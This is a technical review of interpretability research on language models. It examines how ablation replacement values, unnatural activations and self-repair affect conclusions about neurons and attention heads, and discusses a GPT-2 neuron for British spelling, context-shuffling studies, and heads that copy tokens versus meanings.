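Fixing L3N669 at its English average deletes information that the text is German. It also inserts false information that the text is English. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes these two sources of damage as deletion and spoofing, and argues that only deletion measures a component's importance. To keep spoofing to a minimum, its method replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

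a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(model with the component set to a, intact model)]

The loss L measures how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the intact model's. The experiment ablated attention heads and whole MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, the damage with the best constant was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% under resample ablation and 11.1% under zero ablation. So even with mean ablation, about two-thirds of the damage came from the replacement value. The share for a single neuron such as L3N669 could be quite different.

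As with mean ablation, the result depends on which texts are used. On German text alone, the best constant would be close to the neuron's usual German activation, so a fair test would need both German and English text.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) show in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* how much the damage can depend on what replaces a neuron's activation. They counted each number in a head's output as a neuron, chose half of the neurons in a model's attention heads at random, and replaced their activations in several ways. The table gives the percentage of tokens that the models then predicted correctly. OPT and Mistral predict the next token, while RoBERTa fills in hidden words.

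| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Each neuron's most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Average | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Values from random tokens | 27.5 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Values from text written by a model | 29.9 | 17.9 | 16.1 |

Every replacement removes whatever the neurons encoded about the input, so the gap of more than 30 points in Mistral comes from the replacement values. No value always does the least damage. With 90% of the neurons replaced in RoBERTa, zero did less damage than the average or the most common value.

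### Combinations that never occur naturally

The English average is an ordinary activation for L3N669. But in a German text, it appears alongside thousands of other activations typical of German, a combination the model may never produce by itself.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exchanging single coordinates can create such combinations. In the simplest case, the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Two of these activations, c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r), lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives c + (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same problem arises for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

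An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which it deviates, but it can activate a part of the network that is inactive on all natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units that outputs class A when their sum is positive and class B otherwise. They then added the average difference between the two classes to each B input, which should change its class to A.

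| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both B inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered inputs count as A. For the first, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that the added vector carries the class.

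*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) found a similar gap in a real model. Gemma 2 2B has an SAE feature that is more active on names the model has no facts about, and earlier work had used it to make the model decline to answer. On 400 questions about such names, setting the feature near the top of its natural range changed the share of declined answers by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it far above that range raised the share by 12 points.

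The unnatural combination of an English value with German text can't fully explain the damage from ablating L3N669. At checkpoint 20, the neuron already distinguished the two languages well, yet setting it to its English value in German text raised the loss by only 0.4%. The later damage could occur only because other layers had come to depend on the neuron. But the damage doesn't show whether those layers lost information they needed or processed the text as if it were English.

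### Later layers can hide the damage

An ablation can also do little damage even when the component matters. One cause is self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated one. Che and Li cite earlier studies that found this after ablating an attention layer or head. Another cause is redundancy, in which other components were already doing the same job before the ablation, as with the six neurons for "an" in Llama.

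Che and Li run three tests to detect this, using values that a component takes on natural inputs. They pair a question about an unknown name, which the model tends to decline, with one about a known name, which it tends to answer. Removal gives the component its "known" value in the "unknown" question, much as Quirke and colleagues gave L3N669 its English value in German text. Installation gives it its "unknown" value in the "known" question. For rescue, they alter the behaviour with a change earlier in the model, then restore the component's natural value and measure how much of the behaviour returns. If several components carry the same information, removing one may do nothing while restoring one brings the behaviour back.

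Che and Li applied the tests to a direction that separates known from unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installation reproduced 89% of the natural difference in declined answers, but removal eliminated only 7% and rescue recovered 26%. In Gemma 2 2B, installation reproduced 27% and removal eliminated 61%. Someone who ran only the ablation would have dismissed the direction in Llama, although inserting its value was almost enough to produce the behaviour. Che and Li think compensation may explain why removal had so little effect. The installation test for L3N669 would set the neuron to its German-text value in English text and check whether German tokens become more likely.

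Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, found that later layers partly cancelled a change to one neuron in one case and amplified it in another. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick a number from a range and altered neuron 8172 in layer 29. For the range 21 to 40, later layers cancelled about two-thirds of the neuron's direct effect on the first digit. For 1 to 40, setting the neuron to zero changed the answer from 23 to 17. The direct effect of removing the neuron's output accounted for only about 7% of the first digit's shift from 2 towards 1, while changes in the output of four later MLP layers accounted for about 87%. These percentages come from adding up each layer's contribution, so they don't show what would happen if those layers were held fixed.

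### Knowledge neurons

A similar dispute concerns facts. In 2022 Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is located in two to five "knowledge neurons". When they set these neurons to zero, the probability of "Ottawa" fell and other words were largely unaffected. The objections come from Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*

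The method gives each neuron a score based on how the probability P of the correct word changes as the neuron's activation rises from 0 to its actual value ā:

score = ā · ∫ P′(γā) dγ, for γ from 0 to 1

Since only this neuron varies, the integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the drop in probability that zero ablation would cause. The search for knowledge neurons therefore selects neurons by ablation damage. The procedure then adjusts a threshold until between two and five neurons remain, so the method itself produces the small number.

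Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar. They tested BERT on 283 pairs of determiner and noun, in sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. One neuron scored highly for both "this" and "that", and another for both "these" and "those". If the method finds neurons for grammatical number as readily as neurons for facts, then finding a neuron this way is poor evidence that it stores knowledge. Suppressing the neurons also seldom changed which word the model ranked first, and the patterns they captured relied on superficial cues, such as which words often occur together.

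Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which affect how likely words are in particular surroundings. They also propose stricter tests for methods that edit facts. A model edited so that Canada's capital is Rome should also predict that Rome is the capital of Canada, and a change to what dentists do about "toothache" should carry over to "tooth pain". ROME, a method that rewrites MLP weights, failed both kinds of test.

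L3N669 directly boosts a fixed list of German words, which fits this description well. But a neuron that affects which words the model predicts can still depend on context. To prefer "those" to "that" before "horses", BERT needs information about the noun, and the plural neuron's high score came from sentences with many different nouns. The critique weakens the inference from ablation damage to stored knowledge more than the claim that such neurons are sensitive to context.

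### Values from a matched prompt

A replacement value does less harm if it comes from a nearly identical text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used such replacements on Qwen3-4B Base. Their prompts present a false theory, give several worked examples of it and then ask a question about the real world. The examples often lead the model to give the false theory's answer. For each prompt, the researchers made a second version that kept the theory and question but left out the examples.

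On 486 theories, they searched layers 24 to 35 for neurons whose activation rose when the examples were present and whose output directly favoured the false answer. They tested these "context-induction neurons" on 209 other theories by replacing the neurons' activations in the full prompt with their activations in the prompt without examples. As a control, they did the same with five random sets of neurons from the same layers, roughly matched for how consistently the examples changed their activation. The table shows how far the replacement shifted the model's scores, in logits, from the false answer towards the correct one.

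| Neurons replaced | Selected neurons | Range of the five random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.001 to 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.069 | −0.020 to 0.011 |

Ablating the selected neurons has a larger effect than ablating any of the random sets, but the effects are tiny. The largest shift, 0.069, raises the odds of the correct answer against the false one by about 7%, and one of the standard errors that Li and colleagues report is 0.035, about half that shift. With only five random sets, the selected set would also have a one in six chance of coming first even if it were no different from the others. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the ablation of one induction head with ablations of 24 random heads, which lowers that chance to one in 25.

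The controls resemble the selected neurons in how their activations respond to the examples, but differ in which answer their output favours. The comparison therefore mainly shows that neurons chosen for promoting the false answer also promote it slightly on new theories. It doesn't show what activates those neurons. Li and colleagues point out that removing the examples also shortens the prompt and changes its layout, and they don't claim that these neurons are specific to learning from context. The highest-ranked neuron changed in the same direction on only 60% of the theories.

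A matched prompt of this kind is hard to construct for the German neuron because translating a text into English changes almost every token. An experimenter can keep the value natural or keep the surrounding words constant, but doing both is difficult with two languages.

### The same output with different effects

Even a perfect measurement of a neuron's effect applies only to the contexts tested. In three related Qwen models, Huang and Liu made the same small changes to a neuron while asking for numbers from seven different ranges. They compared the resulting shifts in the first digit's scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts have the same direction. For the direct effect alone, the average cosine between ranges was at least 0.993 in every model. When later layers could respond, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.78 because the rest of the model processed the same neuron output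 differently for different ranges.

*Context Is King* (2026) reports a clearer case in Gemma-31B, although the experiment replaced a whole residual vector rather than one neuron's activation. The researchers asked the model which item follows another in a sequence, and replaced the vector of the item in the question with that of a different item. The model always named the item that follows the replacement, using the new order if the prompt had imposed one and the familiar order otherwise. The inserted vector identified an item, and the context determined what the model did with it. The German trigrams are similar, because the completion that L3N669's activation favours depends on which tokens have just appeared.

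Huang and Liu also tested how much of a natural difference between contexts their neuron carries. For the range 1 to 40, setting the neuron to zero raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were 17 from 2% to 77% on new wordings of the request. They then took pairs of prompts that asked for either any number or a random number from 1 to 30, and gave the neuron in one prompt its activation from the other. On a scale where 1 means that the predictions fully match those for the other prompt and 0 means that they are no closer, the result was −0.06. Replacing the whole residual vector at that layer gave 0.42. The layer contained information about the request, but hardly any of it was in the neuron, despite the large effect of setting that neuron to zero.

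## Can a context neuron be no more than a weighted word count?

Ablation shows how a neuron's activation affects the rest of a model, but not which words produced that activation. For many first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, we can largely identify those words from the weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) derives a formula in which several attention heads together give these neurons little more than a weighted count of the preceding words.

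Unlike the first-layer neurons in Pythia, these do receive information about earlier tokens, which comes from the layer's twelve heads.

### From attention to a word count

The weight that a head at position t gives to position i comes from a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

A(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σ exp(s(t, j)), summed over positions j up to t

The score s(t, i) is the product of the query at t and the key at i, divided by a constant. GPT-2 adds a vector for the position to the vector for the token, so the key contains both. If it were a simple sum of a token part and a position part, the score would split into two terms and its exponential into two factors. A rescaling step before attention mixes the two parts, so Gibson constructs an approximate key that keeps them apart. Writing x(i) for the token at position i, this gives

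A(t, i) ≈ P(i) · C(x(i)) / D, where D = Σ P(j) · C(x(j))

P(i) is the positional kernel, the weight that position i would receive if all the tokens were the same. C(x) measures how strongly the head favours the token x at any position. D is the softmax denominator, which makes the weights add up to 1. The current token determines the query, so P and C also depend on it, and Gibson therefore keeps that token fixed.

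Gibson compared these approximate weights with the true ones on 100 texts. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) was typically about 0.05, which means the approximation puts about 5% of a head's attention on the wrong positions.

D is the only place in the formula where one token affects the weight of another. It is an average of C over the text, weighted by the kernel. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, its variance would be roughly

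Var(D) ≈ Var(C) · Σ P(j)²

For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 400 positions, Σ P(j)² is 1/400, so the standard deviation of D is a twentieth that of C. If a head puts all its weight on one position, the two standard deviations are equal. D is therefore nearly constant for heads that spread their attention widely and weight different tokens similarly.

Gibson uses six first-layer heads of this kind, whose kernels decline slowly with distance. Their denominators were fairly stable across 1,000 texts. Three of the heads give more weight to very common words such as "the", so their denominators vary more, and program code produces outliers in two of them.

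The last step is to see what the heads contribute to a neuron. Let v(x) be the vector that a head passes on from the token x, and w the neuron's input weights. If D always has the value D̄ and the six heads share one kernel, their joint contribution to the neuron's input is

Σ P(i) · g(x(i)), where g(x) = Σ C(x) · (w · v(x)) / D̄, summed over the six heads

This leaves out another rescaling, which Gibson also treats as constant. Each word now has a fixed contribution g(x), positive or negative, and the neuron receives the average of these contributions, weighted by position. Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. It takes the values of D̄ from a single "calibration text" and everything else from the model's weights.

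### A neuron for British spelling

Gibson used this formula to list the words that contribute most to each neuron. The search kept neurons with at least 20 large contributions, and most of their lists have a recognisable theme, such as astronomy, Christianity or programming.

Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Its 50 largest contributions include "colour", "favour", "centre" and "whilst", and its 50 lowest include "color", "favor", "center" and "gotten". The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so Gibson found it without seeing any text that activates it.

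Several of the highest entries are fragments, such as "recogn" and "emphas", while the lowest include the whole words "recognize" and "organized". This is probably because of how GPT-2 splits words. If "recognize" is one token but "recognise" is split into "recogn" and "ise", the fragment "recogn" is evidence of British spelling.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "colour" contributes 6, "favour" 5, "center" −6 and every other word 0. Two texts each contain all three words once, in different orders, and both have reached the token "the".

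| Word | Contribution (invented) | Positional weight in text 1 | Positional weight in text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "colour" | 6 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "favour" | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "center" | −6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The sums differ only because recent words have more weight. "Center" is further back in text 1, and "colour" is further back in text 2. With equal weights, word order would make no difference.

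### How accurate is the count?

To measure the six heads' true contribution, Gibson replaced the token at the current position with "the", left the rest of the text unchanged and ran the model. Gibson then multiplied the heads' combined output by the neuron's input weights to get the contribution. Gibson repeated this for every position, replacing only that position's token each time. Without the replacement, the contribution would also depend on the current token, which determines the query and is one of the tokens the heads attend to. Because the current token is always "the", differences between texts at the same position can come only from the preceding words.

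On 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the formula and the true contribution was 0.9485 across the selected neurons, and the median fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. If the predictions could be shifted and rescaled to fit, a correlation of 0.9485 would leave about 10% unexplained, since 1 − 0.9485² is 0.10. The two medians may come from different neurons, but the gap suggests that some of the error is systematic. For example, Gibson shows that the formula consistently underestimates the input to a neuron for religious text when the text is the Bible, which has an unusual density of very common words.

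These figures cover only the input from the six heads. The neuron also receives the embedding of the current token and the output of the other six heads, some of which attend mainly to nearby words, so it could respond to a short phrase as well as to the count. The fit for neuron 704 could be better or worse than the median.

### Two readings of the same neuron

Neuron 704 is arguably context-sensitive, because its input on the same token "the" depends on the preceding words. In a long text, no single word determines the result, because hundreds of words contribute to it and American spellings can cancel out British ones.

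In a short prompt, a single word could matter much more. The positional weights add up to 1, so with ten tokens the average weight is 0.1, and "colour" alone would add about 0.6 in the invented example. The same neuron could therefore be token-driven in a ten-token prompt but not in a long article.

It is less clear whether the neuron represents a variety of English or only a list of words. One argument for the first reading is that counting words is a very good way to identify a variety of English. A naive Bayes classifier, a standard method for sorting texts, adds up

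log( p(x | British) / p(x | American) )

over all the words x in a text. If both varieties are equally common beforehand, it chooses British when the total is positive. This is the best possible rule if words occur independently of each other within each variety. The contextual circuit has the same form, except that it averages the contributions and gives recent words more weight. A person who had to identify the variety would also look for words like "colour" and "whilst". On this reading, the neuron represents the variety of English, and the word count is simply how the model works it out.

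The word list is the best argument against this. Besides spellings, it contains "London", "BBC", "NHS" and "Manchester", and the words with the lowest contributions include "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball". An American newspaper's report on British hospitals would therefore count as partly British. Gibson used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to label the neurons, and its label for this list was "UK Culture and Governance". The list fits both that label and a variety of English, which are different properties. It doesn't exactly fit "Commonwealth", since "Dublin" and the euro sign are among the top 50 and Ireland left the Commonwealth in 1949.

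### Inputs that would separate a count from a property

Tests on ordinary texts can't distinguish between these readings, because British spelling, British topics and British authors usually occur together. Three kinds of constructed text could separate them.

- Shuffled order. If we scramble the words of a British article, a count should change only a little. This is a weak test for neuron 704, since a reader could also tell that the scrambled text was British. It would be much more informative for a property that depends on sentence structure, such as who did what to whom.
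- Quotation. An American article about spelling might quote "colour", "favour" and "centre" many times. A count would rise with each quotation, while a representation of the article's own variety should stay American.
- British topics in American spelling. In an article about the NHS that uses "color" and "organization", the two kinds of evidence would pull a count in opposite directions. A representation of spelling variety should simply be American.

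Gibson tested the neurons on natural texts, and apparently no published experiment has tried any of these three on neuron 704. The materials are easy to find. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists several collections of paired spellings, including one of sixty American words with their British counterparts.

The design of the first layer largely determines how the first two tests would turn out. A first-layer head reads the embedding of the token "colour" and its position, and quotation marks around the word can't change either. They can only add a contribution of their own or slightly alter the denominator. Moving a word changes little apart from its positional weight. For the six heads, these tests would mainly check Gibson's approximations. The respelling test would be more informative because it would show how much of the total comes from spelling and how much from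 topic.

In deeper layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron for "return" in Go, the outcomes of all three tests are still open. There, the vector at each earlier token can already contain information about that token's surroundings. Quirke and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment to the shuffling test, in which random common German tokens apparently activated the German neuron. Gibson's derivation doesn't transfer directly to Pythia, because Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which can make a head's preference between two tokens depend on their positions.

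### Shuffling the context of a whole model

Shuffling experiments on whole models have a longer history. They indicate how much of a model's use of context a word count could explain, but they don't show what a single neuron responds to.

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that local word order matters to LSTM models only within the most recent 20 tokens. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) obtained a similar result for transformers by shuffling the first 256 tokens of a 512-token text. The predictions hardly changed more than 50 tokens after the shuffled part.

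Both studies shuffled text for models that had learned from normal text. As with ablation, some of the damage may therefore come from the unfamiliar input and not from lost information. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided this problem by training a new model for each kind of shuffling. Their models had the GPT-2 design and learned from Wikipedia. Each one received 512 altered tokens followed by up to 512 normal ones, and the researchers computed

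information removed = (L(altered) − L(full)) / (L(none) − L(full))

L is the prediction error when the earlier 512 tokens are altered, intact or absent. The result is 0 if altering them doesn't increase the error, and 1 if the error is as high as with no earlier text. They measured this separately for the first 256 tokens after the altered part (mid-range) and the next 256 (long-range).

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
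|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle blocks of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each block of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the preceding 512 tokens of the document | 55% | 69% |

In this work, mild changes to word order remove little of the mid-range information, but a complete shuffle removes most of the long-range information. People often cite the work as evidence that word order in distant context hardly matters, which fairly describes only the first result. Shuffling words within sentences removes less than 15% of the information in both ranges according to the abstract, but 55% in the long range according to the results section. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only about 4%, so the total amount of information to remove is small.

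A pure word count, which doesn't change when the words are shuffled, could thus account for about 59% of the information that the earlier text contributes in the mid-range and 16% in the long range. It also matters which words the text contains. Keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the mid-range information, while replacing the text with an earlier passage from the same document, usually on a similar topic, removed more than half.

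More recent models use word order to some extent at much greater distances. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,024 tokens of context before a 30-token target, either in order or scrambled. In ten collections of texts, the benefit per token of ordered over scrambled context fell roughly as 1/distance and was still positive near 1,000 tokens. If the decline were exactly 1/distance, the tokens 10 to 100 places back would contribute as much in total as those 100 to 1,000 places back.

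Most of the long-range benefit came from the content of intact sentences, while their order mattered mainly within about 100 tokens. Barenholtz's main measure scrambles nearby words along with distant ones. When a second test scrambled only one distant stretch, the effect remained positive but fell faster with distance. Barenholtz also didn't retrain the model on scrambled text, so some of the effect could come from the unfamiliar input.

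An experiment could shuffle text to different degrees and measure how a single neuron responds. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) does this for vectors that represent a whole text, shuffling blocks of eight, four, two or one words. In T5, a Google model, the similarity to the original vector fell from 0.906 with blocks of eight to 0.729 with single words, while an average of the plain token embeddings stayed near 0.90 throughout. A neuron that counts words should behave more like that average, and one that depends on phrases should respond less as the blocks get shorter.

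### Attention without word order

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, extend the word-count idea to every head in a model. For each pair of a current token and an earlier token, they measure the average attention a head gives. They also average the vector that the head passes on from each earlier token. On a new text, a replacement head built from these averages divides its attention among the tokens present according to the average attention and passes on the average vectors. It ignores word order and the distance to each word.

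They made this replacement wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, about 65% of positions. In three Pythia models, it raised the loss by almost nothing until about training step 100, by which time training had already lowered the loss by more than three nats. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms.) At that stage, the heads' attention to a word depended on little more than how often the word occurs. The increase in loss from the replacement then grew quickly, and after about 100 billion tokens of training it was 2.5 nats in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 2.8 in the 12-billion-parameter one. An increase of 2.5 nats makes the probability of the correct token about 12 times lower on a typical prediction.

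Trained GPT-2 also depends heavily on more than word counts. On 60 passages of natural text, the replacement raised its loss by 2.36 nats, and shuffling the context raised it by 2.53. Both figures include the effect of unfamiliar input, so they probably overstate how much information the order carries.

A model that uses word order overall can still contain heads that count words. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their output departs from these averages. Two of Gibson's six, heads 8 and 10 of the first layer, were among the 15 that depart least. This agrees with Gibson's result but is weaker support than it seems, because the ranking averages each head's output over many contexts before comparing. Heads that always attend to the previous token also score low, although word order determines their output. The ranking table also lists head 10 as a duplicate-token head,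 which attends to earlier copies of the current token. With "the" as the current token, such a head would attend more to earlier occurrences of "the", and its denominator would depend on how many there are.

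## Do attention heads copy tokens or meanings?

Neurons receive all their information about earlier words through attention heads. A head can copy either the token at an earlier position or the meaning of the word there. If it copies the meaning, later layers receive information that is already unaffected by rewording.

### From exact to fuzzy copying

Induction heads copy the literal token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the small models where researchers first found them, this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each position with the token that came just before it. The induction head then attends to a position that follows an earlier copy of the current token, and copies the token at that position.

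For larger models, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that is due to be repeated and make the model more likely to predict it. The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against equating this definition with the two-head mechanism, because a head can meet the definition without using that mechanism.

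Olsson and colleagues also proposed that similar heads in large models match patterns approximately. Such a head would respond to an earlier word that resembles the current one, and predict something similar to what followed the earlier word. By their own rating, they had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context in small models without MLPs, but only medium, correlational evidence for this in large models.

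Translation is a difficult case for any head that copies one token at a time. The French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" have different numbers of tokens, so their tokens can't be matched one to one.

### The second token of "waxwing"

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. One of their examples is the bird name "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt is a sequence of random tokens ending in "bar", followed by "waxwing" and a line break, then the same random tokens and "w". A model that copies should continue with "ax".

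In a corrupted version of the prompt, other random tokens replace everything before the line break, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers run this version but give one head, at the "bar" after the line break, the output it had in the intact prompt. They then measure how much more likely "ax" becomes. With c₂ as the second token of a word,

concept-copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the head restored) − P(c₂ in the corrupted prompt)]

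The restored output is at "bar", one position before "w". If the head carried only the next token, "w", it would add nothing, because "w" is already in the prompt. To make "ax" more likely, the head must carry information about more of the word than its first token. Later layers must then move that information from "bar" to "w".

The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the first of them, r₁, directly at "bar":

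token-copying score = average of [P(r₁ with the head restored) − P(r₁ in the corrupted prompt)]

A head could also get a high concept-copying score by carrying a list of the next few tokens, whether or not they form a word. To check for this, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raises the probability of the second random token. Some heads raised it, but in all four models, the largest effect was at most a third as large as the largest effect for real words and names.

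The effects are small in absolute terms. In Llama-2-7b, the top head's concept-copying score is 0.0011, meaning it raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point, though this is about ten times the next head's score. The score also doesn't distinguish meaning from spelling, since a head that copied "waxwing" purely as a string of letters would score equally well.

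### Two sets of heads with little overlap

The heads with the highest concept-copying scores are mostly different from those with the highest token-copying scores. Across all heads, the two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while the token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

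Token heads and concept heads also attend to different positions. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier research had found that models gather information about a whole word at its last token, so a head that copies whole words should attend there. But head 2 of layer 11, which has the third-highest token-copying score in the model, also attends to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy whatever comes next, whether it is a token or a word.

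### Damage in both directions

To find out what each set of heads does, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with its tenth entry missing. In some prompts, the second list contained English translations, synonyms or antonyms of the words in the first. In others, it contained the same English words, the same words with different capitalisation, or the same random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads from one of the two rankings with those heads' average outputs over ordinary text.

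| Model | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer; copying and capitalising do not | Copying nonsense fails; the other tasks hold up |
| Llama-3-8b | Similar, but capitalising seems to use both sets | Similar, with the same exception |
| OLMo-2-7b | Tasks that need meaning suffer most, but copying nonsense also gets worse | Similar to Llama-2-7b |
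| Pythia-6.9b | Tasks that need meaning suffer most | Translation, synonyms and antonyms suffer along with copying nonsense |

Neuropsychologists call such a pattern of opposite impairments a double dissociation. It is much stronger evidence than one ablation, because removing the concept heads could damage translation and spare copying nonsense even if no head specialised in meaning. This could happen if both tasks relied on the same heads but translation needed more of them.

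The second ablation rules this out. Suppose that accuracy on both tasks rises with how much of the shared mechanism remains. Translation is worse without the concept heads than without the token heads, so less of the mechanism must remain without the concept heads. Copying nonsense should then be no better without the concept heads than without the token heads, but in Llama-2-7b it is much better.

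Feucht and colleagues take the idea of two copying routes from research on reading. Some people with brain injuries understand written words but misread them as related ones, as when one patient read "canary" as "parrot". Others can read a word only by sounding it out. Together, the two conditions suggest that readers can recognise a word as a whole or assemble it from its letters. A language model would also have two routes for copying, which explains why Llama-2-7b can still copy English words after losing either set of heads.

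The choice of heads is also less circular than in many ablation studies, because Feucht and colleagues chose the concept heads by their role in copying names and then tested them on translation. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages can itself cause damage, but that damage is unlikely to produce opposite results for two sets of heads treated the same way.

Pythia is the main exception. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but note that Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. The two kinds of copying may not be fully separate in Pythia.

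Word length also matters. When the researchers repeated the test in Llama-2-7b with words of a fixed length, removing concept heads harmed translation less for single-token French words. Token heads and concept heads were still distinguishable, but more clearly for words of two or three tokens. Token heads may therefore help with meaning when a token is a whole word.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

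Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. "In many cases" became "many times", and "a kind of opalescent light" moved to the end. Llama-3-8b, prompted to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as a single line that does the same thing.

These are selected examples, and the researchers removed 32 heads because removing more stopped the copying altogether. Results also varied between models. Llama-2-7b and OLMo-2-7b changed what the Python code does, and Pythia's version of the sentence ended with a claim, absent from the original, to agree with the lines under discussion. With only 16 heads removed, Pythia copied almost word for word.

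Word meanings alone don't easily explain the reordering in the first example, since something must keep track of how the words fit together. Removing the token heads shows that the rest of the model can do this, but it doesn't show which components are responsible.

### Learning meanings without learning to copy

Some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token-copying scores earlier in training. This raises the possibility that heads must learn to copy tokens before they can copy meanings.

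Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link between copying and more abstract skills. They trained a one-billion-parameter model but ignored its errors wherever repeating an earlier pair of tokens would have given the right answer, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The model was about two-thirds less accurate than a normally trained one at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever matched repeated patterns strongly, compared with 12 in the normal model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

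Concept heads still developed in the model with less copying. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers are not simply copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. The normally trained model averaged 20.6%. When the researchers also made sure the correct answer didn't appear among the examples, the model with less copying scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%.

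This counts against the hypothesis that induction heads account for most learning from context, at least for these tasks. Olsson and colleagues measure such learning by the gap in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens. The altered model got worse on this measure during training, so the measure seems to depend largely on literal repetition. The evidence on meaning is weaker for translation, where both models scored below 7%. Some copying survived, so it could still have helped the concept heads to form.

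### A word without a language

Removing the concept heads harms translation, but this doesn't show what those heads output. They could output the word's meaning in a form independent of any language, or the foreign word itself for later layers to translate.

Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "niño" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they inserted the outputs of 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, and they found similar effects in Llama-3-8b and for other combinations of languages.

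The inserted outputs determined the word but not the language of the answer, so they didn't carry a finished Italian word. This is good evidence that the model can express these outputs in more than one language. Proving that "niño" and its Chinese equivalent produce the same activations would require a direct comparison, because the outputs might still contain a trace of Spanish that the later layers ignore, or might be closer to English than to other languages.

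The language of the answer depends partly on function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of these heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. The same method failed to change answers from Chinese to Italian. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head.

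### The same word in different contexts

A head that copies the meaning of "cardinals" should copy different things from a text about birds and a text about the Catholic Church. Feucht and colleagues show an example of this on their project website. They add up the matrices W through which the top concept heads pass on information:

L = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ

Multiplying a residual-stream vector by L keeps mainly what these heads would copy from it. When the researchers multiplied the vector at "inals", the second token of "cardinals", by L, the result favoured words about sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt.

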